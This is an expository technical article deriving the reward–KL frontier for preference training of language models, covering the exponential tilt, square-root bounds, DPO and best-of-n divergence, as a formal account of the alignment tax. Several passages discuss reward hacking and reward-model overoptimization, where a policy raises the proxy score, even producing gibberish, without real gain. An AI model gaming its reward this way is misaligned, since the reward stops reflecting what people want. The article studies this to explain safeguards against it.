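# KL-regularized preference optimization as a formal account of the alignment tax

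## The alignment tax and the KL penalty

The alignment tax is the ability an AI system loses, or the extra work its developers take on, when they make it safer or better behaved. Developers of language models usually pursue that goal by training on human preferences. People compare answers, a second model converts their choices into a numerical reward, and further training shifts the language model toward answers with a higher reward. Most versions of this training also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each amount of drift has a best attainable reward. If drift stands for lost ability, the curve of best reward against drift shows how much ability must be given up to reach a given reward. That assumption doesn't follow from the mathematics of the curve and needs its own support.

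### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's earliest citation for *alignment tax* is a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano said he might compromise on alignment if there were a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent. His talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), covers ways to reduce the tax, such as designing algorithms that are easier to align.

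In its early sense, "alignment tax" covered more than lost performance. On the *Alignment Tax* page of the forum LessWrong, the term also covers extra developer time and compute. "Aligning an AGI [artificial general intelligence] adds significant development time", a 2017 text by Yudkowsky in the reading list of the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, is only about time.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the tax by comparing models' test scores with and without a long prompt. The prompt, a very light method of alignment, contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better, which is presumably why that part of the paper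 is headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in the test's formatting moved them far more. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

Within months, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a heavier intervention than a prompt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human preferences to produce InstructGPT, and used "alignment tax" for the drop they then saw on several public language benchmarks. Like Christiano, they were concerned about incentives, because a tax gives people a reason to use the more capable unaligned model. They measured the tax in benchmark points against GPT-3, whereas Askell and colleagues had compared each model with and without the prompt.

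### Policies, rewards and divergence

The formal account treats a language model as a probability distribution that, given a prompt x, assigns every possible response y a probability π(y|x). This is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or fragments of words). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. For InstructGPT, it was GPT-3 after supervised training on answers written by hired labelers.

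The reward comes from comparisons because people are poor at absolute grades, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed in early experiments. A standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, links the comparisons to a score r(x,y):

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

The difference between two rewards is therefore the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. Equal rewards mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% preference, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time and split each ranking into pairs. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only differences, so they set the zero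 point by giving the labelers' own demonstrations an average score of 0.

The learned reward is an estimate of human preference. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of the labelers predicted the choices of the others 69.6% of the time. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the learned score that training optimizes, from the gold reward, the true preference that the proxy estimates.

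For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the log ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a customer complains and the model has two possible replies, one courteous and one curt. The reference policy picks each half the time, and the new policy is courteous 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. A policy that is always courteous has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the reference were courteous only 1% of the time, that policy's divergence would be ln 100, about 4.61 nats. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if the new policy can produce an output that has zero probability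 under the reference.

The log ratios of the tokens add up along a response, so long responses can accumulate large divergences. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats over 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. An average log ratio of 8 means that the new policy is typically about 3,000 times more likely than the reference to write the text it produces.

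Preference training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is an exchange rate: the reward that one more nat of divergence has to earn. Give the courteous reply a reward of 1 and the curt one 0, and set β to 0.5. Staying at the reference yields 0.50. Being courteous 90% of the time yields 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72, and being courteous always yields 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the last step is not worth taking. At β = 0.1 it is, since the same two policies then yield 0.86 and 0.93. The problem also has a constrained form, in which one fixes a KL budget Δ, the largest divergence allowed, and maximizes the reward within it. The optimal policy has an exact formula, a reweighting of the reference policy by the exponential of the reward.

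### Two reasons for the penalty

The penalty is older than preference training of language models. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes a task reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* used a sequence model trained on data as the prior and maximized expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the divergence from that model. This is equivalent to the objective above with c in place of β.

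Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human choices. They found that two runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a KL target. On an artificial task with a known reward function, they also plotted reward against divergence alongside the theoretical optimum, and remarked that policies with higher divergence earned more reward but produced less natural text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same penalized reward to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and the InstructGPT work followed its method.

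Why penalize drift at all? Most of the reasons in these early papers have to do with the reward model. It learned from a limited range of text, and outside that range its scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the policy's outputs to stay close to those in the reward model's training data, and Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the failure it guards against as a policy that degenerates into gibberish which happens to score well. (Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues mention a benefit for the training process too: the penalty rewards variety, so the policy is less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer.)

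The other reason to keep the policy near the reference model is to preserve that model's abilities. A pretrained model can do many things that no labeler scored, and a policy that stays near it should still be able to do them. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this argument when they explained that their labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so they relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues did not list it among the purposes of their penalty, and had little reason to, since they wanted only summaries from the model. The argument is now common. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe KL penalties as one of the two usual ways to keep safety training from eroding a model's general skills. The other is to mix general data into the training. They accept that KL penalties often help, but call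 them "soft constraints" because they discourage change in general instead of targeting the changes that do damage.

With a perfect reward model, unreliable scores would no longer be a reason to limit drift. The risk of losing abilities would still be a reason for as long as the reward left some of them out. A flawless record of which chat replies people prefer, for example, would still contain nothing about translation from French. A nat of divergence is therefore a unit of alignment tax only when the penalty is meant to protect abilities; if the concern is unreliable scores, the divergence indicates how far one should trust the reward.

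A policy can also have a large KL divergence from the reference policy without giving worse answers. Suppose the reference begins 1% of its answers to each prompt with a certain stock sentence, and a new policy begins every answer with that sentence, then continues as the reference would. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference is 4.61 nats on every prompt, but apart from any effect of the sentence itself, its answers are as good as the reference's answers that begin the same way.

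### Three quantities under one name

Discussions of the alignment tax conflate three quantities with different units. The most familiar is the number of benchmark points lost. Sun and colleagues define the tax as a model's score on a general evaluation suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. The tax is negative when the model improves, as Askell and colleagues' larger models did on coding.

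Giving up helpfulness for harmlessness is a different loss. Askell and colleagues expected the two aims to conflict whenever someone asks for help with a harmful activity. Faced with this conflict, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. One can express this loss in units of reward, as the helpfulness score a policy gives up to stay under some limit on harm. A model that declines to explain how to build a bomb gives up some of that score, but it may be as capable in chemistry as before.

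The tax can also be measured as divergence from the reference policy, in nats. Divergence is never negative, so it cannot represent a bonus like the one Askell and colleagues found. Its baseline may also differ. Ouyang and colleagues measured lost benchmark points against GPT-3 but penalized divergence from the supervised model they had trained from GPT-3. Any ability lost in the supervised stage would count toward the tax in benchmark points but not toward the divergence.

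Researchers still openly use divergence as a stand-in for lost capability. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write that a small divergence is desirable because "it implies that the capabilities of the reference policy are largely preserved". They also say that tighter estimates of the divergence help guarantee that a model keeps its core capabilities. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call the divergence "a proxy" for how much general capability the model retains. They observe that the field typically measures progress by the reward a method reaches at a fixed divergence.

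"Implies" is a strong word for the support that Beirami and colleagues offer at that point, which is a citation of four works. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite three of these (Gao et al., Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al.) for findings on reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises without a matching gain in what people want. Those findings are evidence for the reliability reason. Only the fourth work, by Balashankar and colleagues, is described as a theoretical analysis of the link to capability.

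KL divergence does not by definition measure the alignment tax, because it depends only on the probabilities of responses, not on their quality. If the two replies to the customer were instead a wrong answer and a right one, and preference training raised the probability of the wrong answer from 50% to 90%, the divergence would still be 0.37 nats, the same as when training favored the courteous reply. The divergence is also averaged over a particular set of prompts, usually those used in training, and a benchmark may use quite different ones. Divergence could serve as a measure of the tax only if a given number of nats limited how far the rate of correct answers can fall, and if that limit were still informative at divergences like the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for. Does such a limit exist, and do trained models behave as it implies?

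## Deriving the most reward available at a given divergence

A limit of that kind would give the most ability a model can lose at a given divergence. The most reward it can gain at that divergence is easier to find and can be derived exactly. The derivation treats the reward as a fixed function, so the result applies to both proxy and gold rewards.

### The exponential tilt

Consider a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. The constrained problem is then to

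maximize E_π[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ

and the penalized problem is to

maximize E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Lagrange's method turns the constrained problem into something very like the penalized one. It attaches a price to each constraint, subtracts the priced constraints from the objective, and looks for the point where small changes no longer help. The constraints here are that the divergence stays within Δ and that the probabilities sum to 1. With prices β and μ, the function to maximize is

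L = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·[Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − Δ] − μ·[Σ π(y) − 1]

where the sums run over all responses. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one response, and setting the result to zero, gives

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − μ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(−1 − μ/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so it can only be whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing it as 1/Z, we get the exponential tilt:

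π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Since Δ dropped out when we differentiated, the penalized problem leads to the same formula. The only difference is that β is an unknown multiplier in the constrained problem and a coefficient we choose in the penalized one.

The tilt multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. A response that the reference never produces therefore still has zero probability, however high its reward, and two responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. If the reward measured only courtesy, the tilt would make courteous replies more likely but would not change the mix of right and wrong answers among equally courteous replies.

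A zero derivative shows only that the tilt is a candidate. To see that it is the maximum, rearrange its formula as r(y) = β·log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z and substitute this into the penalized objective. For any policy π,

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β)

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contains this identity as a lemma. On the right-hand side, log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence from the tilt is zero only when π is the tilt. So the tilt is the unique optimum, and every other policy falls short of the optimal value by exactly β times its divergence from the tilt. The only condition is that Z be finite, which *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states explicitly in its version of the result. Any reward with an upper limit meets this condition.

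The formula is impractical to compute directly because Z is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) avoids this problem for a toy language model in which each token depends only on the one before and the reward is a sum over neighboring pairs. Computing Z then takes one matrix multiplication per token. Real models and rewards lack this structure, so reinforcement learning has to approach the tilted policy by gradual adjustment, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

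### A model that is safe nine times in ten

Suppose that on some prompt the reference answers safely with probability 0.9, and that the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the weight of the safe answers by e, about 2.718, and leaves the unsafe ones alone. The weights become 2.446 and 0.1, so the probability of a safe answer is 2.446/2.546, or 0.961. Smaller values of β push it higher:

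| β | Probability of a safe answer | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ (the reference) | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.937 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.095 |
| approaching 0 | 1.000 | 0.105 |

The first quarter of the divergence needed for perfect safety achieves about three-fifths of the improvement. Perfect safety requires a divergence of at least −log P_ref(safe), which here is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats. This is because any policy that gives only safe answers diverges from the reference by −log P_ref(safe) plus its divergence from the reference's own distribution over safe answers. The perfectly safe policy with the least divergence therefore removes the unsafe answers and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Refusing every time is also perfectly safe, but if the reference refuses only 1% of the time, this requires a divergence of at least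 4.61 nats.

The divergence needed for perfect safety also depends on how unsafe answers are distributed across prompts. Suppose a model is always safe on nine prompts in ten, and on the tenth gives a safe answer only once in a thousand tries. Its overall safety rate is still 90%, but perfect safety now requires a divergence of 6.91 nats on the bad prompts and none on the others. The average is 0.69 nats, more than six times the earlier figure. The overall safety rate therefore gives only a lower bound on the divergence needed, and this bound is exact when every prompt is equally risky.

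### The shape of the frontier

Lowering β traces out the reward–KL frontier. The algebra is simplest in terms of t = 1/β, the strength of the tilt. Differentiating the tilt's expected reward and its divergence gives

dE[r]/dt = Var(r) and dKL/dt = t·Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the tilt itself. Dividing the first by the second, the slope of the frontier is 1/t, which is β. At the point that a given β selects, one more nat earns β more reward. The table bears this out: between β = 1 and β = 0.5, safety rises by 0.0245 and divergence by 0.0348, or 0.70 per nat, which lies between the two values of β.

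The slope falls as the divergence grows, so the frontier is concave. At the reference policy, β is infinite and the curve starts out vertical, so the first improvements in reward require almost no divergence. Concavity can also be shown without calculus. An equal mixture of two policies has the average of their rewards, and because KL divergence is convex, its divergence is at most the average of theirs. The frontier therefore can't dip below a straight line between two of its points.

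The curve stops rising when only the highest-reward responses are left. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution converges on those responses in their reference proportions, and the divergence approaches −log P_ref(best), where P_ref(best) is their total probability under the reference. In the safety example, the curve stops rising at 0.105 nats because the reward has only two values and most answers already get the higher one. A learned reward gives nearly every response its own score, so there may be a single best response. If that response had 100 tokens with an average log probability of −1 under the reference, the curve would keep rising until 100 nats, far beyond the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

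Between the reference and the saturation point, divergence increases continuously as β falls (unless every response has the same reward). Each budget in that range therefore corresponds to exactly one β, at which the constrained and penalized problems have the same solution. A lemma in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) states that the unique solution to the constrained problem is the tilt whose β makes the divergence equal to Δ. No such β exists when Δ is beyond saturation, a restriction the lemma leaves implicit.

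The penalized and constrained problems can differ when the reward has no upper limit. Suppose that under the reference the chance of a reward above s is e^(−s), an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A β of 1 or less is too small for this tail. Z is then infinite and the penalized problem has no solution, because some change to the policy always raises the expected reward by more than it raises the penalty. The constrained problem has a solution at every budget, always with a β above 1. This case is artificial, since a model with a maximum response length has only finitely many responses and so a highest reward.

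With more than one prompt, the most reward available depends on whether the divergence limit applies to each prompt or to the average. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues apply the same limit to every prompt, which generally requires a different β for each. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, limits the average, so all prompts share one β and divergence can be larger where it increases reward most. Suppose the safety example also includes a second, equally common prompt on which the reference is safe only half the time. At β = 1, safety on the two prompts rises to 0.961 and 0.731, an average gain of 0.146 at an average divergence of 0.068 nats. Allowing 0.068 nats on each prompt instead would raise safety to 0.989 and 0.683, an average gain of only 0.136. The usual training objective has one β, so it corresponds to limiting the average.

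How different from the tilt can a policy be if it does almost as well? Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget whose reward is within ε of the optimum has a divergence of at most ε/β from the tilt. This follows from the identity above. The policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals β times its divergence from the tilt, and that shortfall can't exceed ε, since the tilt spends the whole budget and the other policy spends no more. In the safety example with a budget of 0.026 nats, a policy that is safe 95% of the time earns 0.011 less than the tilt, so it must be within 0.011 nats of it. (The actual figure is 0.0014.)

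For the alignment tax, this lemma is arguably more useful than the formula for the tilt. Two training methods that both come very close to the frontier at the same divergence must produce nearly the same policy, however they work, so neither has much room to preserve abilities that the other loses. The tilt's effect on any other score then depends on that score's covariance with the tilt's weights under the reference. The lemma is weaker under aggressive optimization. At β = 0.01, a policy whose reward falls short by 0.01 can still diverge from the tilt by one nat.

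### The square-root law

Before there was a theory of these curves, experimenters noticed that the gain in reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. Mroueh credits the observation to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) and, for reinforcement learning, to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

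Mroueh proved that a square root is the most one can get if high rewards are rare enough under the reference. The precise condition is that the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning that for some constant σ and every t,

log E_ref[exp(t·(r − E_ref[r]))] ≤ σ²t²/2

A normal distribution satisfies this with equality, with σ as its standard deviation. Under this condition, every policy π obeys

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref))

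Mroueh takes the inequality from a standard lemma on concentration of measure, but it also follows quickly from the identity for the penalized objective. A policy's divergence from the tilt can't be negative, so for every β the policy's gain is at most β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·log E_ref[exp((r − E_ref[r])/β)]. Under the sub-Gaussian condition, the second term is at most σ²/(2β). With σ²/(2β) in its place, the sum is smallest at β = σ/√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)), where it equals the bound.

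The argument doesn't depend on the training method, and Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can exceed this bound. A reference model whose rewards have a fatter upper tail can raise it. For sub-gamma rewards, a class with somewhat fatter tails, his bound has an additional term proportional to the divergence itself. For example, tilting the exponential reward from earlier gains 10 units of reward at a divergence of 7.6 nats, whereas the square-root formula with the same standard deviation of 1 would allow only 3.9.

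However, the bound can be much higher than the reward any policy can achieve. Any reward between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = ½, so in the safety example the bound on the gain at 0.026 nats is 0.114, while the best policy gains 0.061.

### An exact expression for the gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replaced the inequality with an equation. For the tilt, on every prompt,

E_{π_β}[r] − E_ref[r] = β·[KL(π_β‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_β)]

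The second divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_β), averages log(π_ref/π_β) over responses from the reference. The proof starts from the tilt's formula, log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z. Averaging both sides under the tilt gives KL(π_β‖π_ref) = E_{π_β}[r]/β − log Z, and averaging them under the reference gives −KL(π_ref‖π_β) = E_ref[r]/β − log Z. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels log Z and completes the proof.

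In the safety example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.0260 and 0.0347 nats. Their sum, 0.0607, equals the increase in the probability of a safe answer from 0.9 to 0.9607.

When the reward is normally distributed under the reference, the tilt reaches the square-root bound exactly at every divergence, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues call that bound non-achievable and present their equation as disproving the square-root scaling. If the reward has standard deviation σ, the tilt raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The divergence is σ²/(2β²) in both directions. Their equation then gives a gain of β·(σ²/β²) = σ²/β, and the square-root formula gives σ·√(σ²/β²), which is also σ²/β.

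So the two results don't conflict. Mroueh's is a ceiling for all policies, in terms of one divergence. The equation of Monteiro Paes and colleagues describes the optimal policy only, and its right-hand side contains β and the reverse divergence, which themselves depend on how the reward is distributed. What their equation does rule out is the square root as a universal formula for the frontier. (Mroueh's introduction also says that the bound can't be met, but the theorem behind the remark tightens it only under a further condition on the tails of the trained policy's rewards. In the normal case the tighter version coincides with the original.)

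At small divergences, the frontier also follows a square root for any reward with a well-behaved distribution. It starts as σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference, because log Z depends only on the mean and variance when the tilt is weak. In the safety example, σ is 0.3. The formula predicts a gain of 0.039 at 0.009 nats, where the true gain is 0.037, and 0.068 at 0.026 nats, where the true gain is 0.061. At saturation it predicts 0.138, and the true gain is 0.100. The formula underestimates the gain for the exponential reward, whose tail is fatter than a normal distribution's.

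If reward follows the square root of divergence in an experiment, the result is therefore evidence about how that reward is distributed, at least as far out as the training went. With a normal reward, the optimal policy at 8 nats has an average reward four standard deviations above the reference's average. Whether the square-root relationship still holds there depends on the upper tail of the distribution, since only about one response in 30,000 from the reference scores that high.

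### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the two-stage procedure is called, first fits a reward to the comparisons and then searches for the tilt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combined the stages by reading the tilt's formula backwards. If a policy is the tilt for some reward, one can recover that reward from the policy's probabilities:

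r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The troublesome Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. Write y_w for the response that the labeler preferred and y_l for the other. The probability of the labeler's choice becomes 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where

m = β·[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]

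Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of log(1 + exp(−m)). It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. In the safety example at β = 1, the log ratios are 0.065 for the safe answer and −0.935 for the unsafe one. Their difference is 1, the original gap in reward.

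Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO reaches the policy RLHF aims for only if the reference is good enough. The log odds that RLHF's optimal policy produces the better response over the worse one are the reference's log odds plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference favors the worse response by 20 to 1, a reward gap of 1 at β = 1 reduces this to 7.4 to 1, so the optimal policy still favors the worse response. Their theorem says that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the optimal policy never favors the worse response on a pair in the data. Testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they found that it did so on 45.5% of pairs.

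The theorem looks doubtful. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the tilt favors. The proof that the methods diverge when the condition fails starts from the tilt, moves a little probability from the worse response to the better one, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the same move also lowers the loss on a pair that meets the condition, so the argument, if sound, would also refute the other half of the theorem, that the methods agree when the condition holds.

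The argument wrongly assumes that the better response in each pair always wins. Under that assumption the loss has no minimum, because increasing m always lowers it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response sometimes wins. When labels follow that model, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each choice matches the true one, so m equals the true reward gap. This is the tilt's equation, and it holds whether or not the reference is good.

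The 45.5% figure probably isn't good evidence about the quality of the reference either. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference's log odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.69. Differences in length alone can separate the log probabilities of two long texts by tens of nats. With a spread that wide, about half of all pairs would violate the condition even if the reference had no bias toward worse answers.

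Yang, Zhang and colleagues have evidence that a bad reference hurts DPO in practice. They trained references on the rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data and ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational ability, the resulting models had length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17%, against 24% to 28% for a modified loss that pushes harder on pairs where the reference favors the rejected response. They didn't train a model with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether RLHF would have done better from the same starting point.

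One better-founded reason for DPO and RLHF to diverge is that a neural network may be unable to represent the tilt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest fit to the true preferences among the rewards its policies can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Two datasets with the same underlying preferences but different pairs can therefore produce different policies. Even when the two methods match, DPO matches RLHF on a learned reward. The theorem about standard DPO in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) compares it with a procedure that learns a reward model from the data and then optimizes it over a restricted range of policies.

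Limited coverage is another problem, because a comparison constrains only the relative probability of the two responses in it. To extend these constraints to whole policies, Yang, Zhang and colleagues assume that, for each prompt, chains of comparisons link all the compared responses. Even then, the data do not directly constrain the probabilities of responses that no one compared.

In practice labelers usually judge a pair once, so the recorded winner wins every time and the loss keeps falling as m grows. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) for the finding that DPO's implied rewards tend toward infinity, often to the point where even preferred responses get almost no probability. Changing β doesn't prevent this, since β only rescales m. β alone therefore doesn't determine whether a DPO-trained model is on the frontier, or where on it, so one has to measure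 the divergence directly.

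## Computing the divergence cost of best-of-n sampling

A developer who wants to know the divergence in advance can use best-of-n sampling instead of training. This method draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. A short formula in n gives an upper bound on the divergence from the reference policy, but on some prompts the bound is far too high. For several years researchers thought the formula was exact, so they didn't measure the divergence.

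### The distribution of the winning response

Suppose no two responses to a given prompt have the same reward. We can arrange all the possible responses along the interval from 0 to 1, from lowest reward to highest, giving each a segment as long as its probability under the reference. Drawing a response from the reference is then the same as picking a uniformly random point and returning the response whose segment contains it. Drawing n responses means picking n points, and the best response is the one whose segment contains the rightmost point.

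All n points lie to the left of a position v with probability vⁿ. If a response's segment runs from a to b, best-of-n therefore returns it with probability

π_n(y) = bⁿ − aⁿ

Here a is the probability that a response drawn from the reference has a reward below r(y), and b is a plus the reference's probability of y. Beirami and colleagues derive the distribution this way. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference, because it must be among the n draws to be selected.

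The same picture applies to the model that answers safely nine times in ten. The unsafe answers occupy the interval from 0 to 0.1, so best-of-2 is unsafe with probability 0.01 and best-of-3 with probability 0.001. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the safe answers keep their original proportions. Best-of-2 is then exactly the exponential tilt with β = 0.42, and its divergence is 0.071 nats. With a reward that takes only two values, every n gives a point on the reward–KL frontier.

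### The formula and its use

A language model spreads its probability over so many long responses that the segments are usually tiny. If we treat them as points, the divergence no longer depends on the reward. A draw from the reference has density 1 everywhere on the interval, and the rightmost of n draws has density n·vⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities under the second:

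KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log v]

For the rightmost point, −log v exceeds s with probability e^(−ns), so it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Substituting −1/n for E[log v] gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best-of-n policy's win rate against the reference is n/(n + 1). The comparison involves n + 1 draws from the reference, n for the policy and one for its opponent, and each is equally likely to be the best.

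| n | Win rate | Divergence in nats, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

Going from 64 samples to 1,000 adds 2.7 nats of divergence and raises the win rate by 1.4 percentage points. These figures don't depend on what the reward measures. Choosing the most courteous of four replies gives the same divergence as choosing the most accurate, and the same win rate when each is judged by its own reward.

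Stiennon and colleagues used the formula in their 2020 work on summaries, and Beirami and colleagues list five later works that did the same. One of these, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, calls the formula exact. Hilton and Gao also describe how to estimate the average true score for many values of n from one batch of samples, by considering every subset of size n. Combined with this method, the formula let researchers plot reward against divergence without computing the probability of any response, which helps explain why it was popular.

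OpenAI's page includes the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single response has a positive probability. A language model never strictly meets this condition, because every response it can produce has a positive probability.

### A coin that breaks the formula

Beirami and colleagues answered with a language model that has only two possible responses, each with probability ½ and one with a higher reward than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The exact divergence is therefore log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

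| n | True divergence in nats | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.175 |

The true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, because the policy can at most return the better response every time, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The formula can overstate the divergence because it measures the movement of the winning point, while the output depends only on which segment contains that point. As n grows, the rightmost of the n points keeps moving closer to 1, but once it is almost certain to be in the right half, the policy barely changes. The excess is exactly a sum over responses. Each term is the divergence of the winning point's distribution within that response's segment from a uniform distribution there, weighted by the probability that best-of-n returns the response. None of the terms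 can be negative, so the formula is never too low.

Published curves that used the formula therefore overstated the divergence of best-of-n, and its real trade-off is at least as good as they showed. The win rate needs a similar correction because a tie counts as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate in general, and the coin's win rate approaches 0.75 instead of 1 as n grows.

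### When the formula is accurate

Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

2n(n − 1)·Σ π_ref(y)²

The sum is the probability that two independent draws from the reference are the same response. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the gap is at most four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)·δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1, which makes repeated responses unlikely. For example, a response of 100 tokens with an average log probability of −1 has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. If no response were likelier than that, the formula would be off by less than 10⁻³⁷ nats even at n = 1,000.

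This condition is stricter than necessary. With 100 equally likely responses that all have different rewards and n = 10, more than a third of batches contain a repeat. The bound then allows a gap of 1.8 nats, more than the formula's value of 1.40, but the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats.

The formula becomes seriously inaccurate once n is large enough that the best response regularly appears among the samples. The true divergence can't exceed −log P_ref(best), the point where the frontier saturates, so the formula overestimates it by at least log(n·P_ref(best)) − (n − 1)/n. In the safety example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.105 nats, but the formula already gives 0.636 at n = 4.

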